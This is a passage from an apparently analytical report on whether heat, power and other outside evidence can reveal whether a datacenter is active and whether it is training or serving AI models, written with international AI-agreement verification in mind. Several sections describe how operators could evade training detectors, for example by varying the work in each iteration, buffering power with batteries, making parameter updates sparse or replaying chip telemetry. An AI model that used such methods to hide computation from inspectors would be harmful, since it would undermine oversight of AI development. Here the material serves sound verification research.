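Measuring both the withdrawal and the discharge would improve an estimate for a tower-cooled site, because the difference between them is the evaporation. The analyst would no longer need to guess how concentrated the minerals become. But most datacenters send their blowdown to a municipal sewer, where it mixes with other wastewater and outsiders can't see it from above.

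The warmth of the discharged water would reveal little. The 100-megawatt tower drains about 14 litres a second. If that water were 10 °C warmer than the supply, it would carry about 0.6 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the site's heat.

A reactor with once-through river cooling needs about 206 million litres of water a day to remove 100 megawatts of heat if the water warms by 10 °C. That is more than 40 times what the tower withdraws. Nearly all of the water returns to the river, still carrying the heat, at a fixed outfall that analysts can find and monitor, as they did at Yongbyon.

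The reactor has no waterless cooling system to switch to in winter, so if the outfall shows no discharge for weeks, the reactor is probably off. But a datacenter may stop using cooling water for just as long because the weather is cold.

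## Can heat distinguish a large training run from inference?

A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working on one job, day and night, for weeks. Inference load depends on when people use the model, so it should be highest in the afternoon and lowest around dawn. If the heat a site releases follows these patterns, an outsider could tell training from inference by whether the heat stays steady or rises and falls each day.

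Electrical power measurements support part of this idea, but they also show that the most distinctive features of a training run last only seconds. A cooling system smooths out changes that fast.

### Power during a training run

Training proceeds in short cycles called iterations. In each one, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, apply the same update and begin the next batch together.

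*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from a large job on Nvidia H100 servers. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and may fall close to its idle power while it exchanges results. Because all the chips do this together, their swings add up, and in the largest jobs they can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. The time between swings ranges from about one second to tens of seconds. In the measured job, most of the swings' energy lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

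Longer dips come at checkpoints, when the job saves the model's state so that a failure won't erase weeks of work. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that power drops steeply at a checkpoint and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. The load can also fall when a phase of training ends. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that this drop can reach 300 megawatts at a large datacenter.

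Failures cause the longest interruptions. *AIReSim* (2026) explains that when a single task fails, the whole job stops, then loads its last checkpoint and restarts after a considerable delay. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 AI processors, the longest any large job ran before failing was 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July. At that rate, a run of several weeks would stop and restart many times.

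Some training jobs drop well below full power between interruptions. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 servers, the total power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, mostly while the partly trained model was producing test images.

### Power during inference

A single inference server's power draw swings just as sharply. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) explains that a chip draws 80 to 90 per cent of its rated power while reading a user's prompt and 40 to 60 per cent while generating the answer. But prompts reach different servers at different moments, so the swings largely cancel across a building.

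Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers to see how far fluctuations in the servers' power cancel out, using power measurements from individual servers and a day of real requests to a Microsoft coding service. The typical variation in power fell from 58 per cent of the average for one server to 13 per cent for the whole hall. The remaining variation was mainly a daily cycle, with a peak 1.19 times the average. The simulation assumes that equipment other than the AI processors draws constant power, which with cooling included is about half the hall's average. The processors' power therefore peaked at nearly 1.4 times its average.

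Records of real requests show the same cycle. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found the fewest requests at around 6 to 8 a.m. and the most at around 3 to 4 p.m. Traffic to three Alibaba services in *RTP-LLM* (2026) also rose by day and fell late at night. *DLB* (2026) found that peaks were lower at weekends, and that the operator's software changed the number of running copies of a model as demand changed. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), the daily and weekly cycles persisted while total demand climbed through mid-2025 and then declined into early 2026.

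Grid engineers, however, describe training as less steady than inference. In *Large Loads*, Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) rate the load of AI training as highly variable and that of inference as moderately variable, and warn that training can start or stop with little warning. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because training varies more over seconds, as the chips work in step, but one enormous run should vary less over a day, since it doesn't depend on people being awake.

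At a site that runs many smaller training jobs instead of one large one, power use depends on when researchers submit the jobs. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at such a site, using job records from a Shanghai AI laboratory, and a year at an inference site, using Microsoft's request patterns. The table gives each site's peak power divided by its average power.

| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning site | Inference site |
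|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

The training site also had a daily cycle, with more jobs arriving after 8 a.m. and the most after 4 p.m. At both sites the cycle faded as the servers filled up. Both sites were simulated and small (10 megawatts and 1 megawatt), and neither ran a single job across the whole building, so the result is weak evidence about the largest training runs. It does show that an analyst can't equate a daily cycle with inference or a flat load with training.

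### What survives the cooling system

Heat from the chips has to warm coolant, water, pipes and metal before it leaves the site. The simplest model of this delay is a first-order filter, in which the heat leaving the site keeps moving towards the heat entering the cooling system, at a speed proportional to the gap between them. If the load swings smoothly up and down, the share of the swing that survives is

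A = 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Here f is the number of swings per second, and the time constant τ is the number of seconds the outgoing heat takes to complete 63 per cent of its response to a sudden change.

Suppose τ is ten minutes, or 600 seconds. A training iteration that repeats every two seconds has f = 0.5, so 2πfτ is about 1,885 and the swing shrinks roughly 1,900-fold. A daily cycle has f = 1/86,400, so 2πfτ is 0.044 and 99.9 per cent of the swing remains, delayed by about ten minutes.

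| Time between peaks | Share of swing left if τ is 10 minutes | Share left if τ is 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 30 seconds | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 69% | 99% |
| 1 day | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The ten-minute time constant is an unmeasured, illustrative value. The time constant equals the heat the system stores for each degree it warms, divided by the extra heat it releases for each degree. If a 100-megawatt site keeps its water 10 °C warmer than the outside air, a ten-minute time constant requires the system to store as much heat per degree as about 1,400 tonnes of water. A site with less water and metal would respond faster, and one with a large storage tank would respond more slowly.

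The choice of time constant hardly affects the conclusion about iterations. If a 100-megawatt site's load swings by 60 megawatts every two seconds, the heat leaving the site varies by about 32 kilowatts with a ten-minute time constant. If the site's coolers are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings at full load, their temperature would vary by about 0.003 °C. A one-minute time constant would raise that to 0.03 °C, still well below HotSat's threshold of 2 °C.

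Checkpoints and failures cause single dips in load instead of regular swings, so they need a different formula. If the load drops suddenly and stays down for a time d, the outgoing heat falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−d/τ) of that drop, where τ is the time constant. With a ten-minute time constant, a 30-second checkpoint would show up at 5 per cent of its full depth, a ten-minute restart at 63 per cent, and an hour-long outage almost completely. With a one-minute time constant, the same checkpoint would show up at 39 per cent.

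In a real cooling system, heat passes through several loops in turn, and each loop removes more of the fast variation. Chillers also switch on and off under their own controls, which could create changes over several minutes that are unrelated to the workload.

### Daily images and hourly readings

An inference site's daily cycle is still present in the heat its cooling system releases, but a satellite that passes at the same local time every day can miss it. HotSat-2 passes at around noon and midnight. A series of midnight images would show the site at the same point in its cycle each night, so its heat output would look constant even if the cycle were large. Comparing noon with midnight would help in principle, but the noon image also includes sunlight on the equipment, and neither time coincides with the peak or the low point in requests.

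An analyst with one image a night could still look for a difference between weekdays and weekends. Suppose four weeks of images include 10 clear weekday nights and 4 clear weekend nights, and each heat estimate has a random error of 25 per cent, which would be very good for a satellite. The difference between the weekday and weekend averages would then have an error of about 15 per cent, so the analyst could not reliably detect a 10 per cent drop in heat at weekends.

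Hourly readings would be far better. Four weeks of them would give 28 readings for each hour of the day, and averaging those 28 would reduce the same random error to about 5 per cent. A peak 19 per cent above the average, like the one Wilkins and colleagues simulated, would then stand out.

The weather follows nearly the same daily cycle as requests. The air is usually warmest in mid-afternoon, when requests peak, and chillers then use more electricity and release it as extra heat. If a site has a constant computing load of 100 megawatts and its chillers draw 25 megawatts in the afternoon and 15 at night, its total heat swings by almost 9 per cent. Taking more readings doesn't remove this effect, because it recurs every day, so the analyst would have to model it from the temperature, humidity and type of cooling.

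Comparing weekdays with weekends can help avoid this problem because the weather doesn't follow the working week. With hourly readings, the error in the comparison would fall to about 2 per cent if the errors in the readings were independent. In practice it would be larger, because a run of warm Saturdays could still skew the result. A drop in heat every weekend would be good evidence that people's schedules drive the load, although those people might be researchers submitting training jobs.

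Hourly readings could also catch interruptions. A cooling system with a ten-minute time constant would spread out the dip from a ten-minute restart, so the building's heat output would stay down by more than a fifth of the drop in server heat for about 19 minutes. An hourly reading would fall within that period about one time in three. A whole building that cools suddenly and recovers within an hour, several times a month, would fit a single synchronised job better than a public service, which usually tries to keep running when some of its servers fail.

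Longer gaps are more ambiguous. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) examined months of power data from a 448-processor research cluster shared by many users. The cluster emptied of jobs for about a day every two to five weeks, which the study attributes to scheduled maintenance.

No satellite currently supplies such readings. Weather satellites that stay above one spot take thermal images every few minutes, but their pixels are about 2 kilometres across, so a datacenter's coolers would fill only a tiny part of a pixel. A fixed thermal camera near the site could take such readings if its owner could keep it there for weeks.

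### Workloads that don't fit the pattern

Even with perfect hourly readings, an analyst would have several possible explanations for steady high heat. The simplest is batch inference, in which a company may queue up millions of prompts, for example to test a model or produce training data for another one. Because nobody is waiting for the answers, this work can run at full speed all night.

Power level doesn't reliably distinguish inference from training. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with four H100s drew about 2.8 kilowatts when it had enough prompts to process, whether they arrived all at once or in a steady stream. Training an image generator peaked at about 3 kilowatts per server. In their year-long simulations, the inference site reached 80 per cent of its design power and the training site reached 73 per cent.

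Large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, probably draws more power than those small jobs did. Ardestani and colleagues say it draws more than any other use of Meta's cluster, which can run either training or inference. But an outsider who sees 80 megawatts instead of 90 can't attribute the difference to inference without knowing how many chips are inside and what power limits the operator has set.

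Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. It trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the parameters to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as inference, and it can take up most of the run. A large run could therefore keep a site hot for weeks, as pre-training does, while most of its chips spend most of their time generating text. An analyst who correctly reported that the site was training a model would still misdescribe most of the computation.

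Some reinforcement learning might leave slower traces. If many chips have to wait several minutes for the longest attempts to finish, the resulting dips in power could partly show in the heat leaving the cooling system. If the cooling system has a ten-minute time constant, a five-minute dip would show at about 39 per cent of its full depth. But operators have good reason to fill the waiting time with other work, and a site running several such jobs would have dips at different times.

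Many sites also mix workloads deliberately. If half of a site's average load is a steady training run and the other half is inference that swings by 20 per cent either way, the total swings by only 10 per cent either way. A weather effect like the one in the chiller example could account for almost half of that. If the operator gives the inference chips batch work at night, the swing may disappear. The site would then look like one large training run, even though training accounted for only half of its power.

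Spreading a run across several sites also weakens the sign. Choukse and colleagues note that a large job may occupy most of one datacenter or extend over several on the same grid. A 100-megawatt run divided equally among five 100-megawatt sites adds 20 megawatts of steady heat to each, on top of the heat from its other work. If a failure stopped the run, all five sites would cool at once, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. To notice this, an observer would need readings from every site within the same few minutes.

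As with the change of purpose at Portsmouth, an outsider would have to know beforehand which machines did which job. A steady 100 megawatts could come from pre-training, batch inference, reinforcement learning, a popular service whose servers are always full, or computing unrelated to AI. A strong cycle that follows the working week is evidence against a single training run filling the whole site. Steady heat is much weaker evidence for such a run, because so many other activities produce it.

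### How power smoothing changes the picture

Operators are also under pressure to steady the power that training draws from the grid. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that North America's grid watchdog issued its highest-level alert in May 2026, after events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disappeared within seconds. Power stations can't follow such changes. According to Nvidia, they may take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

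Choukse and colleagues tested three ways to smooth the load. Software can give the chips extra calculations whenever the training job pauses, which slowed training by less than 5 per cent in their test. Nvidia's GB200 processors can smooth the load in hardware, by limiting how fast power rises and falls and keeping it from dropping below a set floor. With the floor at 90 per cent of maximum power, a simulation based on the measured job used 10.5 per cent more energy. Batteries or capacitors in the racks avoid most of that waste by charging during pauses and discharging while the chips compute.

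Operators have begun to use these methods, though they disagree about how long the hardware will last. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills dips in power use during real training jobs. Oracle chose it partly because it expects the smoothing feature in Nvidia's racks to last only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia staff, call the feature's expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a processor, but say real use will give a better estimate.

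Smoothing the power swings between iterations barely changes what a thermal observer can detect, because the cooling system already removes those swings. The extra calculations do add heat, so a site with a high power floor would release perhaps a tenth more heat than its useful work requires. An analyst who estimated useful computation from that heat would overestimate it.

Smoothing power use over longer periods could remove signs of training that would otherwise appear in the heat released outdoors. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes, and tests in simulation, filling the dip in power at each checkpoint with inference tasks that can wait. A scheduler would start these tasks as the training chips pause and end them in stages as the chips resume work. This would make heat from the two workloads harder to separate because each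 would fill the other's gaps.

### Identifying workloads from electrical measurements

A chip's power draw changes as soon as its activity does, so a meter close enough to the chips can record patterns that are lost in the heat signal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites earlier workload classifiers that used technical data from a computing cluster to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Newer work aims to let an inspector check whether an operator is secretly training a model.

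For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their software identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

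An operator who wants to hide training can make those updates smaller and rarer. In the hardest test, the chip updated only a small set of added parameters and spent most of the time on ordinary inference. The original classifier caught 30 to 74 per cent of these recordings. One trained on other evasion methods caught 48 to 88 per cent, and adding a rule to detect the characteristic drop raised this to at least 98 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which this test didn't use, also mixes a lot of inference with occasional updates, so a classifier might struggle to detect it even when the operator isn't hiding it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and needed physical access to its cables.

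*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and memory use, taken about once a second. The data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 others. Gargiulo and Kulp give the method's average accuracy as 98.2 per cent, falling to 42.6 per cent on the hardest disguise. The method needs no probe, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

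A meter on a building's main supply would be easier to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for such a meter. It looks for the regular rise and fall in power draw caused by training iterations, whose frequency drifts slowly as chips overheat or networks slow down. The software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that it can follow from piece to piece, subtracting points for every jump. Training therefore gets a high score, while inference gets a low one because its strongest frequency keeps jumping.

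In simulations, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of five-minute records from a site running mainly inference. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. The training model was based on published measurements, but the inference model was built for the study and was not checked against real power traces.

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, it identified only 32 per cent of the runs. A cooling system with a ten-minute time constant blurs the signal hundreds of times more than one-second averaging does.

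Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide the beat. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each iteration. With the best version, 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for a full day, but in small-scale tests the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could hide the beat without slowing training, and an operator might install one anyway to protect the grid. Batch inference, or a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, could look like training and cause a false alarm.

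The meter's location also matters when datacenters switch to backup power. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, many datacenters in northern Virginia did so and the grid lost about 3,000 megawatts of load, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. A meter on the grid connection would have made those sites look shut down. Any servers that kept running on backup power would have released as much heat as before, and the generators would have added their own. For that hour or so, a thermal camera might have been a better way to tell whether the sites were working.

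### Has anyone tried it with heat?

No published study appears to have tested whether heat alone can distinguish training from inference. Friedland (2025) examined Landsat 8 images of a datacenter in Atlanta to assess its temperature and heat load, not its workload. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says thermal signatures shift with workload, but doesn't claim that they show what kind of work the site is doing.

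The high accuracy of the electrical classifiers doesn't apply to heat measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can't measure anything slower than 34 cycles per second, and a ten-minute thermal time constant would shrink a swing at that frequency about 128,000-fold. Their classifier therefore relies entirely on information that never reaches the outdoor equipment.

Slow electrical data resemble heat data more closely, and they seem to reveal much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation is consistent with a power record, rather than what kind. Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy use only weakly limits the possible amount of computation when an operator is trying to deceive the inspector. An energy estimate based on heat would limit it even less, because it adds thermal measurement errors.

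To begin testing whether heat distinguishes training from inference, researchers could run power records from known workloads through a model of a cooling system, without a satellite or thermal camera. However, records that are long enough are hard to find. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) has released power data for fine-tuning and inference, and notes that the traces behind earlier studies are often unavailable. But its controlled tests measure individual workloads, while the thermal hypothesis concerns a whole site over weeks. A convincing test would need an operator to release several weeks of site-wide power data from a known training run and a similar period of inference, preferably from the same building in similar weather.

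## How much can heat evidence prove alongside other evidence?

Heat is an uncertain sign of activity, because a running site can look cold and an idle one can look warm. How much one image should change an analyst's mind depends on how often each error happens and on what the analyst already knew.

### Updating on one image

Suppose an analyst thinks a site is as likely to be active as inactive, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that strong heat appears in half of all images of active sites and in 5 per cent of images of inactive ones. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

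odds after seeing heat = odds before × (chance of heat if active / chance of heat if inactive)

The ratio in brackets is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability of activity rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the image shows no strong heat, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, and the probability falls only to about 34 per cent, because an active site would show no strong heat half the time.

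If strong heat instead appears in 30 per cent of images of inactive sites, seeing it raises the probability to only about 63 per cent, and not seeing it lowers the probability to about 42 per cent, even though the method detects active sites just as often as before. Analysts usually can't estimate this false-positive rate well because they have few images of sites that were certainly off. The CSIS study of Yongbyon had at most three such images, too few to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 30 per cent.

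The starting odds matter too. The table uses the 5 per cent rate.

| Situation | Probability before the image | After strong heat | After no strong heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site whose status is unknown | 50% | 91% | 34% |
| A finished datacenter, probably busy | 90% | 99% | 83% |
| A building in a search where 1 in 1,000 is a hidden datacenter | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |

Heat is therefore far more useful for checking a known site than for finding a hidden one. In the search, about 50 ordinary buildings would look warm, and the one datacenter might not. To raise the odds that a building is a datacenter from 1 in 1,000 to even, an analyst would need three independent signs, each ten times as likely at a datacenter as elsewhere.

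### Why a second image counts for less

If the errors in two images were independent, a second warm image would multiply the odds by ten again, to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. But many errors recur. For example, a dark roof that the sun warms on one clear morning will be warm on the next one too.

At Portsmouth, Bernstein faced some errors that recur in every image and others that vary from day to day. If the assumed emissivity of a roof is wrong, it affects every image until someone measures the true value, and the image supplier had smoothed all the data in the same way. Wind can cool one building more than its neighbour on any one day, but it changes from day to day, so averaging many images would reduce its effect.

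If an inactive site that looked warm once has a 50 per cent chance of looking warm again, and an active one has an 80 per cent chance, the second warm image multiplies the odds that the site is active by only 1.6. The probability that it is active rises from 91 to 94 per cent, instead of to 99.

An analyst can make the second image more informative by changing the conditions. A night image removes the sun's effect, and a different sensor avoids repeating the same processing error. An image of the same site when the facility was known to be off would help most.

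### Combining signs at nuclear sites

Analysts of Yongbyon combine heat signatures with evidence from construction, vehicles, official reports and, when North Korea has allowed them, inspections. Unfinished construction can show that a reactor isn't ready to run. Vehicles may be delivering fuel or coolant. An inspector inside the plant can read its instruments.

The absence of a sign often deserves less weight than its presence. In 2021, analysts saw warm discharge from the older reactor and no coolant deliveries, but a lorry could easily have come and gone between two images.

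Several signs can also share one innocent explanation. A hot functional test at a new reactor produces discharge, warm water and steam together, so seeing all three does little to rule out such a test.

The IAEA also uses satellite images of Yongbyon, so its judgement and a think tank's may rest partly on the same evidence. An analyst who counts them as two independent confirmations will be overconfident. Governments may know more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

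The IAEA words its conclusions with this in mind. In August 2021 it reported indications, including the discharge of cooling water, that were "consistent with" the older reactor's operation. The phrase means that a running reactor would produce these signs, but it does not rule out other causes. The agency has sometimes been more direct, as when it described the light-water reactor as in "stable operation".

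The same 2021 report came unusually close to identifying a purpose from heat. A steam plant that serves Yongbyon's reprocessing laboratory, where North Korea separates plutonium from spent fuel, had run for about five months. The IAEA noted that this was consistent with the time needed to reprocess a full reactor core. The agency could make this inference because it already knew what the laboratory was for and how long reprocessing took.

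### Images as a reason to inspect

Bernstein concluded that thermal images could not be a "robust stand-alone" way to monitor enrichment plants, partly because operators could take countermeasures. He recommended using the images alongside inspections to prompt visits, prepare inspectors for what they might find, and reduce how often they need to go.

Under this arrangement, the inspections would also make the thermal images more useful. Inspectors would measure each roof's emissivity and check from time to time that it had not changed by more than a few per cent. Between visits, analysts would use only images taken on clear, calm days with little haze. A change in a roof's surface seen in ordinary satellite images could be enough to justify a visit.

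Prompting an inspection requires less certainty than the other uses of heat evidence. A 63 per cent chance that a supposedly closed plant is running would be a poor basis for sanctions but a good reason to ask for an inspection, which would correct the mistake if the plant was closed. Using heat evidence to reduce the number of inspections is riskier, because inspectors would skip a supposedly closed plant when its images looked cold, and a cold image is weak evidence that a plant is closed.

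For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues describe a similar range of responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or staff more closely, then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases it could demand that the other side switch off some of its AI computers during the investigation. The costlier steps should require stronger evidence, since an unnecessary shutdown could be very expensive for a company.

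### Other evidence about datacenters

Outsiders have more records for a commercial datacenter than for a secret reactor, although few of them show what the site is doing now.

| Evidence | Is the site active? | How much power or heat? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images | Good evidence when equipment is clearly warm | Rough at best | Little or none |
| Permits | Show plans, not activity | Planned capacity | Sometimes name the owner |
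| Substations | Show that power could be available | Rough limit on grid supply | None |
| Electricity records | Strong evidence | Best outside measure of average load | Little from monthly totals |
| Chip records | Show deliveries, not use | Maximum load, if the number of chips is known | Can show that AI work is possible |
| Company statements | Useful if accurate | Sometimes give capacity or chip numbers | Sometimes name the user |
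| On-site checks | Can settle the question | Can measure load directly | Best evidence, if inspectors can examine the computing |

American datacenters normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. According to Epoch AI, these permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the total capacity often matches the site's peak power. But at the largest AI datacenters, backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak. Permits also describe plans that the company may later change.

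Photographs taken during construction can show details that the roof later covers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, which could help analysts estimate its capacity. Photographs can also be used to check company statements, as they were when Khazna announced that its steel structures in Ajman were complete.

Electricity records measure load more directly than heat does, but grid bills leave out power generated on the site. A monthly total also reveals almost nothing about the kind of work the power is used for. A much faster meter might reveal this, as Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations, but using one would take the operator's cooperation or a legal requirement.

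Agreement between these sources can be weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's six estimates for Stargate Abilene were fairly close, for example, but permits, substations, turbines and chillers all follow the developer's plans, so they can agree even if half the servers are missing. To estimate the load, an analyst would need evidence that changes with it, such as electricity use or heat.

A site's purpose can remain unknown even when its capacity is fairly clear. In its September 2026 listing for Google Omaha, Epoch AI gives the site 237 megawatts of IT power and names Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative. AI companies often rent computing from other firms under secret terms, so a photograph of the chillers won't reveal who the customer is or whether that customer is training a model.

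### What proposals for AI agreements ask of satellites

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of these proposals. Six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption. The proposals differ on how much of the monitoring these methods can handle.

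One of the most ambitious proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requiring countries to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. It rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters equivalent to 10,000 H100s or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, but does not rely on it at 100.

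The draft also proposes that investigators look for unusual electricity use. Satellites can photograph the power lines and substations that a large site needs, and inspectors could then visit. For example, the draft suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret datacenter. This is a sensible use of an ambiguous sign, because inspectors would not have to infer what was inside from power use alone.

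Scher and colleagues say that large datacenters generally have distinctive thermal signatures, but they cite no test of this. Refineries, smelters and bitcoin mines also release a lot of heat. A cluster of 16 H100s gives off about 17 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a household boiler, so no satellite could help enforce the lowest limit.

A prohibited training run could also be too short for satellites to monitor reliably. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s could reach the prohibited amount of training in about 28 hours. A thermal satellite that passes every day or two might record one image during the run, or none if the sky was cloudy. Satellites could help find the building, but inspectors would need another way to establish what its chips had done.

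Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and consider satellites most useful as a first filter for sites of about 10 megawatts and above, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. Their main evidence is a test of software that looks for datacenters in satellite images. It found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in the sample, and the four it missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis. They also give no false-positive rate, which would largely determine how many ordinary buildings inspectors had to visit.

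They explain the threshold partly by saying that 10-megawatt sites usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would be unusual on such a small building. However, the much larger buildings at Abilene use air-cooled chillers. The threshold in megawatts will also fall as chips improve. Epoch AI's figures for the newest Omaha building imply that 10,000 H100s' worth of computing there needs about 7 megawatts.

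Electricity use is also ambiguous on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Factories, hospitals and universities can have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining power records with satellite images narrows the list of candidate sites more than either source alone, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power.

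Baker and colleagues, from RAND and elsewhere, propose six main ways to verify an agreement on AI: security features in the chips, devices that monitor chip networks, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images, including infrared ones, are among 15 supplementary methods that they consider too limited or too easy to evade to verify an agreement alone. They consider the images most useful for choosing suspect sites to inspect.

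In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose mainly tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret datacenters. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Tracking would also help if a developer spread one training run across many small sites, none of which stood out. They argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

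Chip records can set an upper limit on how much computing could be hidden, but that limit is still high. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. They think further work could reduce that to about a million. At roughly a kilowatt each, a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, as much as one enormous datacenter or a hundred 10-megawatt ones.

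These proposals disagree less than they seem to. Scher and colleagues would also track chips and send inspectors, and their high rating for satellites applies to finding large sites. Baker and colleagues apply a much harder test, asking whether a method would still work against a government determined to cheat. Given the evidence from Yongbyon and Portsmouth, it is safer to give thermal images the more modest role. None of these plans relies on heat alone to show that a site is training a model.

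### When an operator hides the heat

A determined operator can weaken heat evidence, most of all when an analyst wants to use it to show that a site is inactive. Suppose that concealment reduces the chance of seeing strong heat at an active site from 50 to 10 per cent, while the false-positive rate stays at 5 per cent. An image without strong heat would then lower a 50 per cent probability of activity to only about 49 per cent.

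Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They stress that researchers have studied active concealment very little.

Concealment creates other risks for the operator because more people have to know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including construction workers and suppliers, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. This risk may shrink as AI does more of the research. An agreement can also make concealment itself a violation. Several Cold War arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other means of checking compliance, and Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid countries from concealing chips.

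### What observation and access cost

Remote observation is cheap and needs no permission. Landsat images are free, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution photograph costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. A satellite image can't reveal a model's code or training data, and HotSat's pixels are far too large to identify a person. A drone near the site raises more serious privacy concerns because it could record staff and neighbours.

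Commercial harm from monitoring falls mainly on the datacenter's owner. SatVu advertises that its images can often show a datacenter starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. Competitors and investors could also use such images to learn about a delay. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, which would make it easier for countries to share. That is reasonable for monthly totals, but readings frequent enough to detect training could also show a competitor when a company was training a new model.

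Inspectors inside a datacenter can learn much more, but spies could pose as inspectors to get the same access. Scher and colleagues list possible leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Similar fears have blocked agreements before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up Cold War arms control, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies opposed inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

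Limiting what inspectors learn could help protect confidential information. They might check only randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest automated tests that examine confidential data but report only whether the operator has complied. Many of these tests still need development, while ordinary inspections have a long record. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons.
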